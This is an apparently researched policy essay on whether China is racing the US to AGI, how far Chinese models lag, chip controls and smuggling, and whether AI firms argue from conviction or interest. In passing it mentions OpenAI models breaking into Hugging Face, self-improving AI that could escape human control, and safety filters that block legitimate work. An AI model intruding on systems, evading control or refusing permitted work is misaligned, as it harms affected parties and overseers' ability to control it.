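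Alibaba more likely kept the weights closed for commercial reasons than as another safety measure. It had done the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025, well before the hacking scares of 2026, as The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported. Customers who want the best Qwen model must use Alibaba's cloud, and the free smaller models bring in developers who may later pay for it. Qwen was already the world's most downloaded family of open models, so Alibaba had less need than a startup to give away its flagship to get attention.

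Liang draws the opposite conclusion from the same competition. He told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and that it could still make money. He thinks model companies differ only in time and cost, so none can keep high profits for long. If he is right, secrecy would gain DeepSeek only a few months, and it can earn more by running its models cheaply than by keeping them closed.

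Beijing's draft export rules may shift this balance. They would let Alibaba sell foreigners access to Qwen4-Max without registering anything, but a developer that wants to release an open model worldwide would have to deal with the commerce ministry if the model contains listed technology. The promised shortcuts for open-source technology may keep that burden small. If officials become stricter, more Chinese developers will have a reason to keep their best models closed.

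## Whether China is racing, and whether chip controls hold it back

Liang wants AGI and Alibaba calls AGI its main goal, but the goals of two companies don't show that China as a country is racing. Bessent says American companies can't pause because the Chinese won't, which is a claim about what the Chinese government and Chinese developers would do. Amodei wants to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, so his plan depends on the size of that lead and on whether chip controls can widen it.

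### What counts as a race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing narrowly. A country races when its AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. It avoids anything that slows its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. A government that wants a strong AI industry or wants its army to use AI is competing but not necessarily racing.

Racing looks sensible to people who believe that AGI is feasible soon, that a country that controls it alone will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) adds the belief, which Amodei shares, that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead could become permanent.

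By this definition, the US government talks as if it is racing. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, and Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that the US has not always acted as if it is racing either.

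### The evidence about Beijing

Anthropic thinks China's government is highly motivated to lead the world in AI. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese military strategists describe "intelligentization" as the way to catch up with American forces and then pass them. The army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The government's AI+ program pushes businesses and state agencies to adopt AI quickly.

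This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and use it in war, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because most of it concerns using existing models. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative.

The best-known skeptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He found no support for it in Chinese public rhetoric or public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race, governments would spend heavily on frontier models, researchers would stop moving between countries, and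 companies would not publish their best models' weights.

Some of these signs have weakened since 2025. A state fund and two state-owned telephone companies have invested in DeepSeek, Alibaba has kept its best model closed, and Beijing has drafted export rules for AI technology. But the state fund's stake in DeepSeek is tiny compared with the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project to cost. And in November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government determined to keep its best technology from Americans would probably have stopped that release.

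Skeptics have to rely on public evidence, and a Chinese project to build superintelligence might well be secret. But it would be hard to hide completely, because it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips in a country whose leading developers complain that they can't get enough.

China is probably competing hard for AI leadership without a state-run race to superintelligence. Bessent could still be right, because Chinese companies compete with each other as well as with American ones, and they could refuse to pause for commercial reasons even if Beijing had no plan to win a race. But the absence of a state-run race would weaken the argument that the United States must hurry because a rival government is about to seize a decisive advantage.

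### Whether racing would pay

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about itself. They begin with scores that reflect the advocates' view, then change two of them.

| Your country's choice | Advocates' score if the rival holds back | Advocates' score if the rival races | Adjusted score if the rival holds back | Adjusted score if the rival races |
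|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Rendall and colleagues lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because the rival might win, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI. War could break out because AI capabilities are hard to measure, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also attack if it thought its rival was about to become unbeatable. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research, but easier if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories adds to the danger.

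Racing also leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to do that research together. Advocates of racing reply that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control such models, in which case going slower would also delay safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A country with far better AI could perhaps dominate one with today's models, but not one only slightly behind. Large leads are also hard to keep. Most experts put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, which is too low to stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. A rival that could not steal the model might sabotage the data center.

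With the adjusted scores, racing still beats holding back if the rival races, but the two now score the same if the rival holds back. The case for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Suppose that if the United States races, there is a 90 percent chance that China does too. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. Holding back would be the better choice only if it cut the chance that China races to below 60 percent. At 40 percent, for example, holding back would be worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, but at 70 percent it would be worth only 0.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact scores, but the example shows how much their conclusion depends on American influence over China.

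Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the United States has considerable influence over whether China races, because a country that races persuades its rival that it has to race as well. People who agree with Bessent think that influence is close to zero. If China were certain to race regardless, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would take no position on whether the United States should race too. Restraint could still be better if a two-sided race might well end in human extinction, because that race could then be worse than letting the rival win, and its score would fall below 0.

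Aschenbrenner replies, as Amodei does, that a country can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety. Trump's refusal in September to slow down gives reason to doubt the second assumption. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

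Events in 2026 have strengthened one part of the case for racing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. If AI keeps speeding up AI development, small leads could start to grow, as Amadori and colleagues describe. METR cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

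### How far behind Chinese models are

To estimate the lag, researchers usually take a Chinese or open-weight model, find the first American or closed model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the time between the two. Their estimates range from about two months to ten.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using an index of general ability published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier one, Fable 5.1, had reached 337 93 days before, so Raschka put the gap at about three months. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and by this measure it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

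The official US estimate is larger. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on its own suite of benchmarks and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026), CAISI judged that the model, from the company formerly called Zhipu, was probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 16 finding that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months at hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

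| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |

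Part of the difference is timing. Raschka measured a model that came out after all the other tests, whereas CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro months before Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro existed.

The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are the better guide to real ability. Mowshowitz suspected in *On Kimi K3* that K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use, and he put it at least four months behind, and probably six.

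Two indexes from the same firm can give different results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other index, between Fable 5.1 at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Someone who saw only the October score could easily have concluded that China had caught up.

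Most of these figures are also about open models rather than Chinese models, so they leave out Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, which may be better than the open ones. They also leave out American companies' unreleased models, which are stronger than anything the public can use. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute to build them with, so comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead.

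Models also improve more in a month than they used to. If American developers now improve their models twice as fast as a year ago, a four-month gap is the same difference in ability as an eight-month gap was then. The gap in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same or grows.

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind the best public American ones. The gap is more likely to be in the upper half of that range for hacking and for work unlike the public tests. Anthropic hopes for a much longer lead of one or two years.

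### How many chips China has

Huawei's output is the usual measure of China's chip industry. Based on an analysis of both companies' product plans, Anthropic puts Huawei's computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia is growing faster.

These percentages compare one year's planned production at two companies. They leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would increase the American advantage. They also leave out China's other chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies already use, which would reduce it. Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector only if Washington tightened its restrictions, so the present ratio is presumably lower.

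Chinese chipmakers are held back because they cannot buy extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines and cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Spending more would not solve either problem quickly. Export controls clearly cause the first, since ASML, which makes the machines, could otherwise sell them to China.

It is harder to tell whether the controls have also sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, as Huang believes. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and did not think imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, Nvidia's sales to China would give Chinese developers more compute without making Huawei less determined to replace American chips.

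### Smuggled and rented chips

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Anthropic also cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Renting those chips was legal until the Commerce Department's rule of November 19.

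A rough calculation shows why such leaks matter. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers often use for training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. If the servers in the Supermicro case cost $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips, enough for two such runs at once.

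*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. So one large smuggling operation, or one big foreign data center, could supply enough chips to train such a model. Chip controls cannot easily stop a well-funded Chinese company from doing one large training run, but they can limit how many experiments it runs beforehand and how many customers it serves afterward.

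### How much distillation helps

Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers learn from American models, but people disagree about how much they gain. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from building their own supply of training data. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and that the model's unusual size explains much of the improvement.

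ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A developer a few months behind can copy outputs, but it can also use methods that American companies have already proved, read their researchers' blogs, buy similar training data more cheaply or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

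That would bring the gap just inside the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. But a law against distillation would close only one of these channels, because Chinese researchers could still read papers and notice that a competitor's new method works. Acting against distillation alone would therefore probably add less than six months to the lead, and Anthropic's range looks optimistic unless tighter chip controls add the rest.

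### Whether compute or algorithms matter more

In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. But Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. If algorithms matter more than chips, a country short of chips might still keep up.

Kaplan's evidence includes pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. o3 differed mainly in its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks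 and is rewarded for succeeding.

These figures show that a model can improve without a bigger first stage of training. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so the figures don't show that chips are unimportant. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

His two statements are consistent if, as Anthropic argues, researchers need compute to find better algorithms. A company with more chips can also run more copies of an AI that does research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and says that algorithmic progress depends partly on compute for experiments. In the forecasting model that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms. However, the model assumes this link,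 and it rules out a runaway improvement in software alone.

METR's findings at Anthropic partly test the May paper's claim that compute gives a lasting advantage. METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's speed-up, so the paper exaggerated the importance of large training runs. Its broader claim may still be right, because Anthropic also uses compute to run Claude as a researcher, and it has far more compute for this than any Chinese developer.

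### An elevenfold advantage over time

Epoch AI measures progress in AI software by the fall in training compute needed to reach the same capability. It estimates that this compute falls about sixfold each year, using data on training compute and scores that allow comparison between models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produces such scores by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale.

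Suppose the United States has 11 times as much compute as China, and neither side's supply changes. If only Chinese developers become more efficient, by a factor of six each year, the American advantage after *t* years is 11 ÷ 6^*t*. If both sides make the same gains, the advantage stays at 11 to 1.

| Months from now | US advantage if only China improves | US advantage if both improve |
|---|---|---|
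| 0 | 11 times | 11 times |
| 6 | 4.5 times | 11 times |
| 12 | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 16 | None | 11 times |

In both columns, Chinese developers could train a model as good as today's best American one after 16 months with an eleventh of the compute. In the second column, however, American developers have used those 16 months to build a much better model. Chip controls delay China in reaching any given level of ability but cannot prevent it from getting there. They can therefore only delay a danger that begins at a fixed level, such as a model that can design a pathogen, but where relative strength matters they can preserve a lead for as long as the difference in chips lasts.

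The actual delay is shorter than 16 months, which suggests that China has more compute than the example assumes or that followers improve faster than sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) supports the second explanation. It found that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a developer with an eleventh of the compute would need seven to ten months to match today's frontier. Copying probably accounts for some of that speed.

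Other factors favor the leader. If American developers keep their methods secret for six months, their advantage in the example rises from 11 times to about 27 times. Some improvements also help more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grew as developers used more compute.

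### Findings that would change the picture

Evidence that Beijing was gathering its best researchers and tens of thousands of chips in one secret project would strongly suggest that China had begun to race. So would a ban on open weights combined with firm limits on researchers' travel. If Chinese officials agreed to let inspectors see how large data centers use their chips, the fear of a secret race would be much harder to justify. ChinaTalk and Mowshowitz expect that an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to learn from. If the US slowed down and Chinese progress continued at full speed, Bessent would have been largely right.

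A leading model trained entirely on Huawei hardware would count heavily against the chip controls, and so would a major new method that a Chinese developer discovered first despite having much less compute. The November 19 rule offers a more immediate test. If it is enforced effectively, Alibaba and ByteDance will lose access to many of the chips they rent abroad. If Chinese models then fall more than a year behind on private tests, Anthropic's case will be much stronger. If they are still three to eight months behind at the end of 2027, with little sign of new smuggling, chips probably matter less than Anthropic thinks.

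## Conviction or interest

A company can profit from an argument that is true. Chip controls, for example, work or fail regardless of why Anthropic supports them. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a developer's word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is or how much a three-month delay would cost. Officials have reason to discount such claims if the company gains from being believed.

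### What each explanation predicts

If a company acts out of interest, its policy positions should follow its revenue and change when its business changes. Positions held out of conviction should last even when they cost the company money, and change mainly when the evidence about AI changes.

People's beliefs often match their financial interests. Those who fear AI may found a company that markets itself as careful, and someone who has sold chips for thirty years probably thinks selling them is good. A company can also profit from a sacrifice it makes for safety, because a reputation for caution attracts customers and researchers.

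Suppose you think a company is equally likely to act from conviction or from interest. A company with convictions would turn down a certain contract 80 percent of the time, and a self-interested one 20 percent. If the company turns it down, the chance that it acts from conviction rises to 80 percent. But if refusing also brings good publicity, a self-interested company might refuse 60 percent of the time, and the chance rises only to 57 percent. The best evidence of conviction is therefore a large sacrifice with no obvious reward later.

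### Chips, Chinese customers and Gulf money

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $17.1 billion from China, including Hong Kong, or 13 percent of its revenue. When the US government required a license for the H20 that April, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Huang's argument for selling to China is what you would expect given Nvidia's financial interest. He has made it under two administrations, but that interest was the same under both, so his consistency is weak evidence of conviction.

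Huang does not appear to have backed any policy that he thinks good for America but bad for Nvidia, which would be a better test of his conviction. The closest he has come is a remark about frontier developers, who are among Nvidia's biggest customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, he called their fears a "distraction" and said that if they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He probably meant this as a retort rather than a proposal.

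Anthropic sells no chips, and chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, so self-interest could also explain its support for the controls. Amodei nevertheless says this support has caused problems with industry partners "on whom we are very dependent", in a reply to a critic reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He doesn't name the partners or say how serious the damage was.

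The September 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers is better evidence because it cost Anthropic sales. In his February 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic was earning a little over $5 billion a year at the time of the ban, so $300 million would have been about 6 percent of revenue. The same loss would be a much smaller sacrifice today, at less than 2 percent of the $16.8 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*.

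If Anthropic hoped to please Washington with the ban, it didn't work for long. The next month David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

Anthropic was more flexible about investors. In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that it is hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September, the same month Anthropic cut off its Chinese-owned customers.

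Amodei argued in defense that chips and data centers give an authoritarian government power over AI, while shares without control give it only money. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic held firm when several hundred million dollars were at stake and compromised when it hoped to raise billions. Its convictions seem real but limited by what it thinks it needs to stay at the frontier. The strongest evidence that they are real is that it refused the Pentagon's terms, even though doing so put far more of its business at risk.

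### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's policy has changed direction twice. In 2023, Altman asked Congress to create a licensing agency. By March 2025, OpenAI was proposing a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warning that state rules could undermine national security. In 2026, it again called for outside oversight.

The evidence about AI does not explain the first change. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, so a company that wanted licenses because of the danger had more reason to want them. But by then OpenAI had stronger competitors, including DeepSeek, and the US president had dismissed his predecessor's AI safeguards as onerous. The second change is easier to explain by conviction, because it came after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. But it also came as voters were turning against AI and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares.

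OpenAI may simply ask for about as much regulation as is politically feasible at the time. Anthropic fit that pattern less well in 2025, when it was the only major AI company to openly back California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Amodei answered Sacks's charge by pointing out that the law doesn't affect startups, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

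Meta's policy on open weights has followed its business more closely. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could give models away because selling access to them was not its business. Meta now plans to sell users extra computing power, which gives it more reason to keep its best models private, and Zuckerberg promises to open only some of them.

In 2025, Zuckerberg gave safety as one reason for being more selective about which models Meta opens. But a year later he warned against developers who keep powerful models to themselves. If he believes that warning, safety is a reason to open Meta's best model sooner, so commercial interest explains the shift better than safety does.

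### Share offerings, lobbying and elections

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A private funding round that month valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and the company plans to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Both companies had spent September warning that AI could endanger humanity. Experts and analysts quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracts from harms AI already causes, such as its use in war.

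Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The timing supports Anthropic's answer, since it made the same warnings long before its listing and so did not invent them to sell shares. OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence in its favor than any speech, because the pause delayed its work.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 80 of its 261 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of conviction, because shareholders can sue a company that hides a known danger. The prospectus also promotes to investors a process that Anthropic warns elsewhere could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next and gives Anthropic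 an advantage.

Spending on lobbyists has grown, though the sums are small for companies of this size. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent about $24 million, much of it on matters other than AI. These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for.

The 2026 midterm elections drew far more money, and two rival networks of political action committees spent much of it. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

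| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Amodei, Anthropic and other safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

Leading the Future has a better record partly because many of the candidates it backed were running in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, in a primary in that state. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

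Meta started its own committee, partly to fight state AI rules, as Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, but the money went to many causes besides AI.

Donations this large show that the donors care about the result, but not why. Andreessen has invested in AI companies that regulation could hurt. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it is spending money to promote, which suggests conviction, but it could also afford to comply more easily than a smaller competitor could.

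Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with his company's policy. He gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026, the year OpenAI renewed its calls for oversight. He withdrew a second gift of the same size after employees protested over the campaign against Bores. OpenAI can say the money was his own, but he is its president and signed the White House accord on its behalf.

Leading the Future also used China to win votes. One of its first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, for backing American technology investment "so we can defeat China". Popular Information notes in *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* that the advertisement did not mention AI.

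### Two studies of what companies tell the government

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how companies and officials use the race with China to argue against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that extra speed does more for national security than oversight does by reducing risk. Much of his evidence on companies comes from the March 2025 responses of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan.

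OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about state laws in the same document. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri also found the argument about China in notes Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, years before the race to build chatbots began. The notes warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

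Abiri concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, not security. His quotations show companies citing China to ask for lighter rules, but they don't show that the companies were insincere, because a company that truly feared China would write much the same thing. The administration had also asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so any company that wanted to be heard had reason to use that language.

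He argues from selected passages rather than counting how often each company mentions China or recording what it asks for when it does. Anthropic's submission doesn't fit his conclusion very well, because the company used the language of dominance but also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly. A stronger study would compare these documents with what the same companies told the Biden administration or the European Union. If the companies mentioned China only to governments that wanted to hear about it, that would be good evidence that they were doing so as a tactic.

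Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony, most of them about three lines long, into broad themes. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
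- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies build AI that carries American values, so strict rules would help China or copy it.

Leach concludes that these ideas helped the industry make stricter regulation look impossible or un-American. All three ideas clearly appear in the hearings. For example, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." It is less clear that senators got the ideas from industry. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the genie is out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September.

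The study has other weaknesses. Leach coded the testimony by herself and doesn't report how often each theme came up. She writes that 21 people testified, but also that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. Ten is a clear majority of sixteen but just under half of 21. She also says that Altman was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit companies' power, although at the first hearing he asked for an agency that could take away a developer's license.

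Both studies usefully record how people in Washington talk about AI. They examine what companies said but not what those companies gave up, so they cannot show whether the companies spoke from conviction or interest.

### The charge that China is an excuse

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. According to the Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the statement opens by accusing Anthropic of trying to build self-improving AI before anyone else, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI and that it could put too much power in a few hands. The signers also accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed within days, according to the Center's newsletter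 *AISN #86*.

The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. They can't all want the same policy. Some have commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models. The Center argues, however, that people who work on AI safety have an incentive to criticize Anthropic too little, because its leaders fund most of the field.

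The main evidence against Anthropic is a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company promised in 2023 not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required safeguards, even if this meant pausing while competitors continued. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

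Interest explains this decision well, since Anthropic gave up the promise when keeping it might soon have become expensive. The company's beliefs explain it less well, because Anthropic already thought in 2023 that it had to build advanced models to lead on safety, as Vox reported in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, and it made the promise anyway. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, accused the company of dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

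Anthropic gave up a rule that outsiders could hold it to, but it still seems willing to slow down when it judges the danger to be serious. In November, it delayed training a model even though no promise required it to.

Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, whose complaints included the dropped promise and deals for $500 billion of compute. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and admitted that the company had handled some other matters badly. He then listed choices that had cost Anthropic money in the past year. It had powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June, which he thinks used up much of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own as more permissive.

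Mowshowitz agrees these choices were costly but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The choices are better evidence than Anthropic's essays, although Amodei chose the examples and put no dollar figures on them.

Anthropic's lobbying record is also in dispute. The Center for AI Safety accuses it of trying to weaken bills in California and New York, and *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds European rules to the list. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Both accounts could be right if the company opposed parts of one bill and wanted more from another.

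Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, to critics of the draft bill the company circulated in Congress in the fall. Cimino promised to revise the section that would override state laws. He said the draft left out ideas from Amodei's essay on pacing partly because they were too new to put into legal language.

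An Anthropic spokesperson answered the company's critics more generally in Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, saying that Anthropic wants a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. Amodei argues that this strategy works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier, because other companies are then more likely to copy it.

That argument has little to do with China. The danger from China is a reason for some American company to be ahead, but not for Anthropic to keep up with OpenAI. If the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind, Anthropic could fall two months behind OpenAI and the United States would still lead. Anthropic would lose customers, revenue and influence over the industry. When a developer gives China as its reason for keeping up with other American companies, the charge that China is an excuse is fair. The charge is less fair when applied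 to Amodei's support for chip controls, which he has maintained despite the trouble with partners.

### Fear of rivals, fear of concentrated power, and beliefs about AGI

People at AI companies can race without caring much about money. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that some people at the companies keep going because they feel "locked in a race" with others they consider less responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company pursues self-improving AI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

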